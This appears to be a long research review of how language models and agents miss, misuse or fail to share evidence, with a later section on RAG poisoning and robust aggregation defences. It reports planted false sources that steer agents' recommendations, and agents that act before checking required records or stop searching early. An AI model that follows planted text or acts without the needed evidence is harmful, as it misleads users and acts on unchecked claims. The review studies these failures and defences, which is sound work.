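In small open models, more attention to the evidence therefore tends to accompany higher accuracy, and competition for attention is a plausible cause of the size effect. But no one seems to have lengthened the gold text and checked whether accuracy rises because attention does. There is even less evidence about closed frontier models, whose attention scores outside researchers can't normally see.

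Some earlier results suggest there are other causes too. When Repantis and colleagues lengthened the gold snippet and the distractors together, the gold share in the formula would have stayed the same, yet the model did better with the longer snippets. Longer snippets may be easier to tell apart, which would widen the margins. Gemini 2.0 Flash also used short facts well when they came first, and the formula doesn't include position.

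### Facts that the model finds but doesn't use

A model can also locate the evidence and still answer wrongly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave three open models either 100 pairs of random codes or 30 documents, with the answer in one of them. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer's position from the model's internal numbers for the last token of the prompt. With the pairs of codes, the probe was almost always right, even when the model gave the wrong code or replied that the answer wasn't there. With documents, the probe was also right more often than the model.

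When the answer was in the middle of the context, its location became readable only in later layers. The later this happened, the less accurate the model's answers were for that position.

The researchers call this "know but don't tell", which is a little too strong. The probe only had to pick one of 100 positions, while the model had to reproduce a long random code. A trained probe can also extract information that the model never uses.

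Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, measured more directly whether models use what they read. They took condensed versions of twelve companies' annual reports, added a paragraph about a risk, such as a legal settlement, and padded the result with unrelated text. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the probability that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model would recommend selling the shares by 3.2 percentage points. At 32,000 tokens and above, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. But when asked directly about the risk, the model stated the facts correctly for all twelve companies, even at 128,000 tokens. The paragraph still influenced a 27-billion-parameter version at that length, but by 3.4 points instead of 10.5.

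The paragraph's content was just as readable in the model's internal numbers in long contexts as in short ones, so the model hadn't failed to take it in. Liu and Liu then interfered with the routes by which it could reach the decision. Blocking the heads that attended to it most selectively changed nothing. Blocking every head's access to it removed 44 to 48% of its effect. Some of this model's layers also keep a running summary of fixed size, and swapping in the summary from a report without the paragraph removed about two-thirds of the effect. (The two figures add up to more than 100% because the routes feed into each other.)

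The work is a preliminary draft, the effects it reports are small, and many models have no running summary of this kind. Still, it is good evidence that a model can report a fact when asked about it directly but fail to use the same fact when making a judgement. The manager asks whether the firm may end the contract, not whether the supplier has granted an exception, so the agent has to connect the two itself.

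### Why position can matter

Position effects come partly from the structure of the model. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, a restriction known as causal masking. If three tokens always divide their attention evenly among the tokens available to them, the third is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. After two layers, it is 61% the first token, 28% the second and 11% the third, because the first token also reaches the third through the second.

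*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates how a token's influence depends on its position in longer texts. With *H* layers of even attention, a token a fraction *x* of the way through the text has an influence of (ln 1/*x*)<sup>*H*−1</sup>/(*H*−1)!. Influence is the same at every position with one layer, but concentrates near the start with more layers.

Real models also have connections that carry each token's own information straight to the next layer, which works against this pull. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that these connections, causal masking and the way models encode position often together produce a U-shaped curve.

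Training can change how much a fact's position matters. In experiments reported in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), a U-shape appeared when the training data had a particular kind of positional bias, and disappeared when the data had none. Differences in training may therefore explain why some newer models show little or no position effect.

Causal masking also makes order matter. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), 21 models answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the researchers stopped the answer options from drawing on the passage, as happens naturally when the options come first, average accuracy fell from 69% to 42%. An agent that opens the warehouse note before the email has a similar problem, because its representation of the note can't reflect the email's information about late deliveries. It has to go back to the note after reading the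 email.

### Why combining facts is harder than finding one

Competition for attention can explain why a model misses a fact, but not why it struggles to combine many facts that it can find. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, suggest that models can pass only a limited amount of information from one part of a text to another. In their mathematical model, wherever the text is split in two, the second part can use only a short summary of the first, made without knowledge of what follows, and a few tokens that attention picks out from the first part. A task is hard if the size of the summary or the number of tokens has to grow with the length of the text, and easy otherwise.

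Finding a needle is easy by this definition, because attention has to pick out only one thing. Hard tasks include following a chain of links through a network and deciding whether most items in a list are positive, which requires the summary to hold a running count. That count takes nine bits for a log of 400 deliveries, and more for a longer log.

A model can easily find one earlier number that adds up to a given total with the last number, but finding two earlier numbers that do so is hard. Attention scores each earlier item separately, and neither number looks relevant without the other. Fragmented evidence can have the same structure, as when only the email makes the delivery schedule relevant. The comparison is loose for just three documents, because this limit on attention matters most when there are many candidates.

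Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models without extended reasoning. Most did consistently well on the easy tasks, but none beat random guessing on the hard tasks with 200 items. In tests with real hotel reviews, models were also much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive, even though a baseline model could judge each review correctly.

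The theory also predicts that step-by-step reasoning should help. Schnabel and colleagues prove that writing down intermediate results can turn any hard task that a computer can solve into a series of easy steps, because each step needs only a little information from the earlier text. But the number of steps may be impractically large. Reasoning limited to about 250 words helped ordinary models only modestly. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such limit and did very well, in some cases using more than 10,000 tokens. Such heavy token use fits the *OOLONG* runs that reached the output limit without an answer.

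Schnabel and colleagues don't know why the limit in real models is so low, but newer models' high scores on GraphWalks show that it has risen. The theory also doesn't explain why a short fact would be harder to use than a long one. A short fact should be easier to pass along, because it contains less information. Missing a short fact and failing to combine scattered ones therefore probably have different causes, and an agent that needs the email, the schedule and the warehouse note could fail in either way.

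## Where do agents lose evidence that they gather or share?

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave the model the gold evidence. A working agent has to find the evidence itself and retain it through many more steps. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents failed to find the evidence and how often they failed after finding it.

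### Six agents and 100,000 documents

The study used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human labellers marked an average of 6.1 documents as relevant to each question, of which 2.9 are gold. Six agents built on open models used the same ReAct loop and two tools. One tool searched the collection and returned an excerpt of up to 512 tokens from each of the five best matches, and the other opened a full document.

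| Agent | Correct answers | Gold documents found | Runs with no answer | Median searches | Median final context (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 | 86,000 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 | 84,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 | 66,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 | 72,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 | 68,000 |
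| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 | 52,000 |

Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of relevant documents that an agent had found by its 25th search (r = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), but hardly at all with the size of the context (r = 0.16). A correlation across six agents is weak evidence, since a stronger model may be better at both searching and reasoning. But the researchers also compared agents on the same questions. On 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not, the agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

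All six agents used the same search program, so the differences in what they found must come mainly from their queries. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches turned up no new relevant document, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as correct ones.

Agents often recognise that a search is failing but keep searching anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned only paragraphs from unrelated questions. When asked, the agents called these results useless 97 to 100% of the time. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 such questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer at that point. The original prompt didn't mention the limit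 of eight actions, and telling the smaller models about it mostly made them wait until the last action to answer.

### What counts as finding the evidence

Liu, Mao and colleagues count a wrong or missing answer as a utilization gap if the agent came across at least one gold document, and as a retrieval gap otherwise. The retrieval gap accounted for 51.6 to 64.1% of errors in five of the agents and 48.0% in Kimi K2.6. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, so agents with similar scores can have different weaknesses.

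The utilization gap includes errors in which the agent found only one gold document, although the average question has 2.9. Some of the gap is therefore incomplete collection, in which the agent found some of the fragments but not all of them. The researchers separate these "boundary" cases from "true extraction" failures, in which the agent found every gold document and still got the answer wrong. Boundary cases made up between 28.6% (Kimi) and 43.2% (gpt-oss-120b) of the utilization gap. Together with the main figures, this means that each agent had found all the gold documents in between 20% and 37% of its errors. The missing documents may not always have mattered, because one gold document may sometimes be enough.

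The count can also err in the other direction. A document counts as found as soon as it appears in the search results, but the agents opened a median of only one to three documents per question. In some of the "true extraction" failures, the agent may never have read the decisive passage.

Leaving out unfinished runs lowered the retrieval gap from 48.0 to 24.4% of Kimi's errors and from 56.9 to 39.0% of Tongyi DeepResearch's. About three-quarters of the wrong answers that Kimi actually gave therefore came after it had found a gold document. The reported figures imply that about 60% of Tongyi's unfinished runs had found no gold document. The researchers explain Tongyi's drop by saying that these runs had often found gold documents already, but removing runs that had found one would have raised the share.

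GPT-4o was given the relevant documents directly to check how many questions were simply hard. It answered 87.5% correctly, and 87.4% with only the gold documents, while the six agents averaged 59.5%. This gap doesn't measure how much the agents lost in aggregating evidence, because GPT-4o was not one of the six. Some of the errors may also be due to formatting, since about a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers closely resembled the answer key.

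### Agents that stop too early

Agents in another test tended to stop too soon. For *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) adapted 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails, then entering them in a spreadsheet. The agents used simulated versions of email, calendars, databases and an online shop. The researchers kept each task's instructions the same but increased the amount of material the agent needed to read, with 75 test cases at each length. A program checked whether the agent had completed the task.

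| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Aggregation is probably not the only reason for the drop. The longer versions contain more courses, products or emails, and the longest exceed the context windows of Claude and DeepSeek.

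Zeng and colleagues also examined the failed runs. One agent had to list every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. In the exam task, an agent used the course website but ignored the exam details in the emails. Agents can also alter evidence they have read correctly. One read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. The researchers did not count these failures, but most models stopped making more tool calls once the material passed about 96,000 tokens, which suggests that incomplete searches were common.

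Differences between the tasks probably explain why some agents search too long and others stop too early. On a BrowseComp-Plus question, an agent has nothing to submit until it finds a candidate answer. In the shop task, an agent that has looked through 100 products already has a result that looks finished. The contract question is more like the shop task, because the agent has a complete answer from the ninety-day clause before it opens the mailbox.

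### Acting before the evidence is complete

An incomplete search does more harm when the agent goes on to act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86, the agent only has to judge a proposed action. In the rest, it must investigate with tools and then take one action, several actions or none. A program checks whether the agent had the required evidence before it acted and whether that evidence concerned the right item. For example, an agent about to refund one charge can't rely on the amount of another, even if the two amounts match.

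They tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop and connects it to its tools). Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest overall score, at 67.2%. It judged 97.7% of the proposed actions correctly but succeeded in only 60.3% of the cases where it had to investigate and then take a single action.

Most failures occurred while agents were gathering evidence, before they acted. When the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, agents stopped investigating too early in 21.7 to 62.9% of runs, depending on the set-up. In the single-action cases, agents made 37.0 to 66.9% of their attempts to act before they had all the evidence. When they had all of it, they succeeded 93.2 to 100% of the time in nine of the ten set-ups and 83.3% of the time in the other.

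This suggests that agents can usually act correctly on complete evidence, but the cases where they gathered everything may have been the easier ones. The scoring is also strict, because an agent fails if it skips a required check, even if its action is right. Agents had further problems on tasks with several actions, such as leaving workflows half done.

In a further experiment on 43 of the single-action cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. Agents in three set-ups still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of runs. In nearly all of these runs, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before acting. When the record was available but contradicted the action, agents were 54.5 to 70 percentage points less likely to act. A missing record seems to restrain agents less than a contradictory one. Oddly, agents also acted less often when the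 requester assured them that the missing record was satisfactory.

### Answering from the wrong file

Some agents have the right document available but answer from a different one. Many harnesses save long tool outputs to files that the agent can open. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this practice in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The agent ran a simulation, then either saw the report in its context or got a table of contents from which it could open sections. Most of the 158 multiple-choice questions had options that differed only in the last digit.

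With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42 to 60% of runs. Instead, they usually read a second output file that they had set up themselves, which gave the results to more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated this to 2.750 and chose the wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs.

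PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations to check whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and answered with it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often whether the report was in their context or they got a table of contents and had to open the report themselves. When they had to open it, they saw the right value and answered with it less often. The researchers also stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs just after the first successful simulation and continued each one under both conditions. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with the report in its context and 61.8% with the table of contents.

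Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. When the researchers told them to answer from the report, the agents almost always opened it, and those that saw the right value answered correctly about 99% of the time. The size of the loss depends on the unusual answer options, since a missing fourth digit would rarely matter elsewhere. But the same habit could matter for the contract if the agent answers from its own note ("notice period ninety days") without reopening the email.

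### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Some agents keep a memory store so that they can use facts from earlier sessions. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such stores by simulating 50 users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past, character and preferences. An agent helped each user with 31 ordinary tasks that could bring up the facts but did not name them. Another model then tried to reconstruct each fact, once from the entire store and once from the five entries that the memory system's search returned.

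Three memory systems scored 0.61 to 0.62 out of 1 when the model read the entire store and 0.47 to 0.54 when it read only five entries. The difference reflects information that the system had stored but did not recall. (A fourth system's store was too large for the model to read in full.) These losses did not show in the agents' ordinary work, because the agents completed about 99.9% of the tasks even without any memory.

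Ma and colleagues emphasise poor recall, but more of the shortfall remained even when the entire store was available. One of the three systems kept every message word for word, yet it scored only 0.62. Its store averaged about 106,000 characters, not much longer than the contract file. Either the model failed to piece the facts together from the text, or the users had never revealed enough. According to a judge model, the conversations had revealed nearly all the facts, but people who checked 30 of the failures blamed on memory confirmed this for only 22.

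Past events were the hardest facts to recover. With five entries, the systems scored 0.23 to 0.35 on events and 0.72 to 0.74 on preferences about how the agent should help. Ma and colleagues think events are harder because a system has to store each one together with its consequence. An exception "for this year only" is closer to an event than to a lasting preference, so a memory system might well keep the supplier's usual terms and lose the exception.

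### Facts that only one agent has

When several agents divide a task, one of them may hold a decisive fact and never mention it. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study the same problem in people. *Consilience* (2026) traces these tasks to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. Everyone in the group gets a shared set of facts that favours a wrong choice, and each person also gets private facts. The group can identify the right choice only by pooling the private facts.

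*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, which consists of 65 such tasks. In one task, four agents choose between three refuges. The shared facts count against North Hill, because it offers little privacy and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these four agents' facts rule out West City and East Town.

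Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and slightly less than a third for GPT-4.1.

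The agents could use a private fact once one of them had stated it. They usually failed because they settled on what they all knew and didn't ask what the others might know. Larger groups did worse. The researchers never told the agents that each had different information, so a firm might get better results by telling its contract agent and its email agent that they have read different files. However, Li and colleagues report that the problem persisted across several ways of prompting.

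The benchmark also favours tasks with a large gap. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents did well with all the facts and badly with only their own share. This selection guarantees a gap before the agents discuss the task, but doesn't guarantee that the gap remains afterwards.

Agents can also discuss the right answer and then reject it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates, mostly between small and medium-sized open models, and analysed the 3,211 that ended wrongly after more than one round. Agents had problems reaching a sound consensus in 83.4% of these and failed to correct an error in 94.9%. The second figure is high largely because debates that ended wrongly had, almost by definition, failed to correct an error.

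Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were about as common in 500 successful debates as in the failed ones. But agents stuck to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group kept a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Agents who started out right but in the minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

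Better access to evidence helped more than adding agents. On two sets of questions that need several facts, adding a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven had no significant effect.

### One request in several messages

A user can also supply the facts one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete requests for things like code, database queries and maths solutions, and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how long Jay will need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

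Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% when models received the complete request at once to 65% when they received it in pieces over several messages. Splitting a request across just two messages also lowered performance. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, the researchers also gave models all the pieces in a single message. They attribute the drop to splitting the request across messages.

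Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it after new facts arrived. Their best attempts at a task were only slightly worse than when they had the complete request, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew considerably. So they could often combine the pieces, but they didn't do it reliably.

An agent also receives its search results piece by piece, and may read the ninety-day clause long before the email. But it knows the full question from the start and doesn't have to answer after each result, so it may be less likely than the models in these conversations to settle on an answer early.

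More recent tests find similar losses. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports drops of 13.7 to 22.4 percentage points for five models, including 19.3 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the result to questions that need several facts, and reports that models do worse when given information in pieces, whether or not they can search for documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though the follow-up questions were new and may have been harder.

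### Finding or using?

These studies reach different conclusions about whether agents mainly fail to find evidence or fail to use it, partly because their tasks differ. BrowseComp-Plus questions are hard to research, so agents are likely to fail to find the right document. In the PHREEQC test, the report is always available, so agents have much less to find.

The studies also define "found" differently, and Liu, Mao and colleagues used two definitions. They repeated their experiment with four agents and 200 questions on the open web. No one had labelled the documents there, so a judge model decided whether the facts an agent had gathered were sufficient together. By this stricter standard, 68 to 88% of errors were retrieval gaps. The stricter standard may not explain the whole increase, because the open web may also be harder to search.

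| Study | When the evidence counts as found | Where most of the loss appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Mao and colleagues, fixed collection | One gold document has appeared | Finding, in five of six agents |
| Liu, Mao and colleagues, open web | A judge considers the gathered facts sufficient | Finding |
| Lin and colleagues | The agent has all the required evidence about the right item | Investigation and timing |
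| Zhang and colleagues | The right value appears in any output the agent read | Mostly use, for GPT-5.2 |
| Li and colleagues | An agent has the fact or another agent states it | Sharing |

In the PHREEQC test, an agent counted as having found the evidence if it saw the right value in its own file, even if it ignored the report. If the researchers had required it to open the report, many of the same runs would have counted as failures to find the evidence.

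The contract question could produce the same ambiguity. Suppose the agent's search returns the supplier's email thread, but the excerpt ends before the exception, and the agent answers "no" without opening the thread. Liu, Mao and colleagues' main count would classify this as a utilization gap, because a gold document appeared in the results. Lin and colleagues would call it an incomplete investigation. A better query, which Liu, Mao and colleagues recommend for retrieval gaps, might not help, because the search had already returned the thread. Better reasoning about the excerpt would help only if it led the agent to open the thread.

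## What happens when some of the sources are false or planted?

The hard distractors in the earlier tests did harm by accident, but people can also write text to change an agent's answer if they can put it where the agent will read it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC reporter named Germain describes posting an article on his little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to people who asked.

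Researchers call planting false sources "poisoning". *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a well-known early demonstration, targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. With five planted texts per question in a database of millions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

### How often planted text works

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, placed false promotional claims in the search results of agents built on 13 recent models. The questions were about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and an attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's product. The success rate averaged 13.4% across the models; it was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

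Other tests give much higher figures. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 60% of 15 scenarios against the same Claude model, and in 46.7% to 93.3% across five models. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which a single unreliable website swayed the most vulnerable agent in 90.5% of cases. These rates depend heavily on what counts as success and how the text reaches the model, so none of them applies to agents in general.

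Chen and colleagues also found that success rose with the number of different sources that seemed to agree, but repeating one source made no difference. The agents evidently gave weight to agreement, which is sensible only if the sources are independent.

Warning the model is an unreliable defence. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a prompt about checking sources lowered the attack's success rate but did not bring it to zero. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, gave a similar warning to the small model Llama 3 8B, and the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. They also tested a detector that caught 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five.

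A model can also resist planted claims by being too suspicious. In a side test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a legitimate piece of software in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything.

### Limiting what one passage can do

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that provably limits the damage bad passages can do. The model first answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a bad passage can corrupt only its own answer. A program discards any "I don't know" answers, extracts keywords from the rest, and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least 3 of those answers or at least 20% of them. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages again.

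Each passage can add at most one to a keyword's count. If *k*′ passages are bad, keywords that already reach the cutoff stay in, and keywords that fall short by more than *k*′ stay out. The attacker controls only the ones in between. Xiang and colleagues have the model answer from every possible combination of these, and certify a question only if all the answers are correct. (They also allow for bad passages that raise the cutoff by adding answers.)

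Another version of RobustRAG averages predictions instead of counting keywords. For each new token, the model calculates probabilities from each passage, and the program adds up each candidate token's probabilities and picks the one with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so *k*′ bad passages can't overturn a lead of more than *k*′.

The table shows accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy, the share of questions the method will answer correctly no matter what one bad passage out of ten contains. Each set had 100 questions.

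| Model and method | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, keywords | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B, averaging | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, averaging | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

Certified accuracy is low because it is a guarantee that holds even against the worst passage anyone could write. Real attacks did less damage to models that were defended. One planted passage cut the accuracy of an undefended Mistral on RealtimeQA from 69% to 16%, but with keyword counting as a defense, the model still got 72% right. Certified accuracy drops to zero when five of the ten passages are bad, because the good ones no longer outnumber them.

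Reducing the passages to keywords loses a lot of information, especially in longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. The model again answers from each document separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model answers from that set. If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

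On RealtimeQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 76% with ReliabilityRAG, 71% with RobustRAG and 77% with no defence. When the top-ranked of ten documents contained a planted instruction, the scores fell to 70%, 68% and 49% respectively. For short biographies without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61. ReliabilityRAG guarantees that if at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes, the chance of a bad document getting through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

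*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate answers, which take time to generate. It represents each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, forms every possible group of three from eight retrieved texts, and picks the group closest to the majority of groups. Its guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted text. If one text is planted, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but if two are, only 20 are clean, so at this size the guarantee covers a single planted text. It limits how far the combined meaning can shift but doesn't ensure that the answer is right.

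Tan and colleagues compared the defences on Mistral 7B, with about a fifth of the retrieved texts planted. "Attack success" is the share of questions for which the planted text led to a wrong answer.

| Defence | Natural Questions, no attack | Under attack | Attack success | HotpotQA, no attack | Under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
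| RobustRAG, keywords | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG returned the fewest planted answers, but on HotpotQA under attack it gave far fewer correct answers than RobustRAG. A model with a low attack success rate can still be wrong for other reasons.

### When honest sources disagree

Sources can also conflict without anyone lying. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963, for the basketball player, and another 1956, for a professor of the same name. A good answer gives both. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a test called RAMDocs from 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. They also added up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant ones.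 A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

The MADAM-RAG method gives each document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains which ones seem sound. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

Compared with putting all the documents in one prompt, MADAM-RAG raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on RAMDocs from 32.6% to 34.4% and Qwen2.5 72B's from 20.6% to 26.4%. The gains were larger on FaithEval, where each question has only one right answer and some documents contradict it. Llama's score rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. Rejecting false claims is evidently easier when the model doesn't also have to keep several true ones.

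### A true fact that only one source states

Robust aggregation works by giving little weight to claims that appear in only one passage, such as the exception in the contract example. Xiang and colleagues don't test a case like this, but applying their cutoff to an invented one shows what would happen.

Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages for the manager's question. Seven state or rely on the ninety-day clause, two are price schedules, and one is the account manager's email. The model answers from each passage separately, giving seven answers of "no, ninety days' notice", two of "I don't know" and one of "yes, without notice". The program discards the two "I don't know"s. A keyword must then appear in at least 20% of the remaining eight answers, which means at least two. "Ninety days" appears in seven, but "without notice" appears in only one, so the model writes its final answer without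 the exception and tells the manager no.

Averaging gives the same result, because one passage can add at most 1 to the total for "yes" while seven support "no". ReliabilityRAG would also drop the email, even if it ranked first, because it uses rank only to choose between sets of the same size.

Now suppose that the email is a forgery. The counts are the same and the answer is still no, but now that answer is correct. A rule that depends only on how many passages support a claim can't both keep the real email and reject the forged one. Xiang and colleagues accept a similar limit, writing that the problem is solvable only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't answer from the passages alone.

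The method is more likely to keep a lone fact when the other passages don't answer the question. If the other nine all produced "I don't know", one answer would remain, the cutoff would be 0.2, and the method would keep the exception. It would also keep a forgery in the same position. The method is therefore most likely to discard facts that contradict something stated more often, as exceptions to a rule normally do.

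Ignoring isolated claims doesn't stop every attack, either. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a defence that ranks isolated documents lower, and notes that planted texts can get past such filters if they are accurate but all take the same side. Such a filter could screen out the account manager's email and still let through a coordinated campaign.

### Facts in different passages

Answering from each passage separately causes another problem when the evidence is fragmented. In the version of the contract question that depends on a late October delivery, the email, the delivery schedule and the warehouse note each contain too little to justify a yes. The model would probably answer "I don't know" from each of the three, and the contract passages would decide the answer. RobustRAG can group passages, but if two needed passages are in random positions among ten, dividing the ten into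 pairs puts those two together only one time in nine. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for later work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones.

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, tested a related practice, having a program score each passage separately and discard those that don't seem to support an answer. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer is in a paragraph about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names, so that paragraph looks irrelevant by itself. On questions that needed one passage, the program scored a passage needed for the answer above one that wasn't 93% of the time. On three sets of questions that needed several passages, it did so 52 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In every test, filtering this way led to worse answers than not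 filtering.

Scoring passages against the test's own correct sub-question raised the figure for later steps from 55% to 84%. Sub-questions written by a small model raised it only to 64%. Splitting the question can therefore help a lot, but only if the model writes good sub-questions.

The evidence on RobustRAG itself is less clear. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, RobustRAG did not lower Mistral's score on HotpotQA when there was no attack. Vicuna 7B lost 11 points on HotpotQA, but it lost more, 14 and 19 points, on two datasets whose questions mostly need one passage. HotpotQA may allow shortcuts, since Kumar notes that MuSiQue's designers wrote their questions specifically to prevent shortcuts.

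### Keeping the lone claim

One way to keep the real email is to give some sources more weight than others. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of good results in the top five from 48% to 72%. The documents came with labels that identified the weak sources, and an agent on the open web usually won't have such labels.

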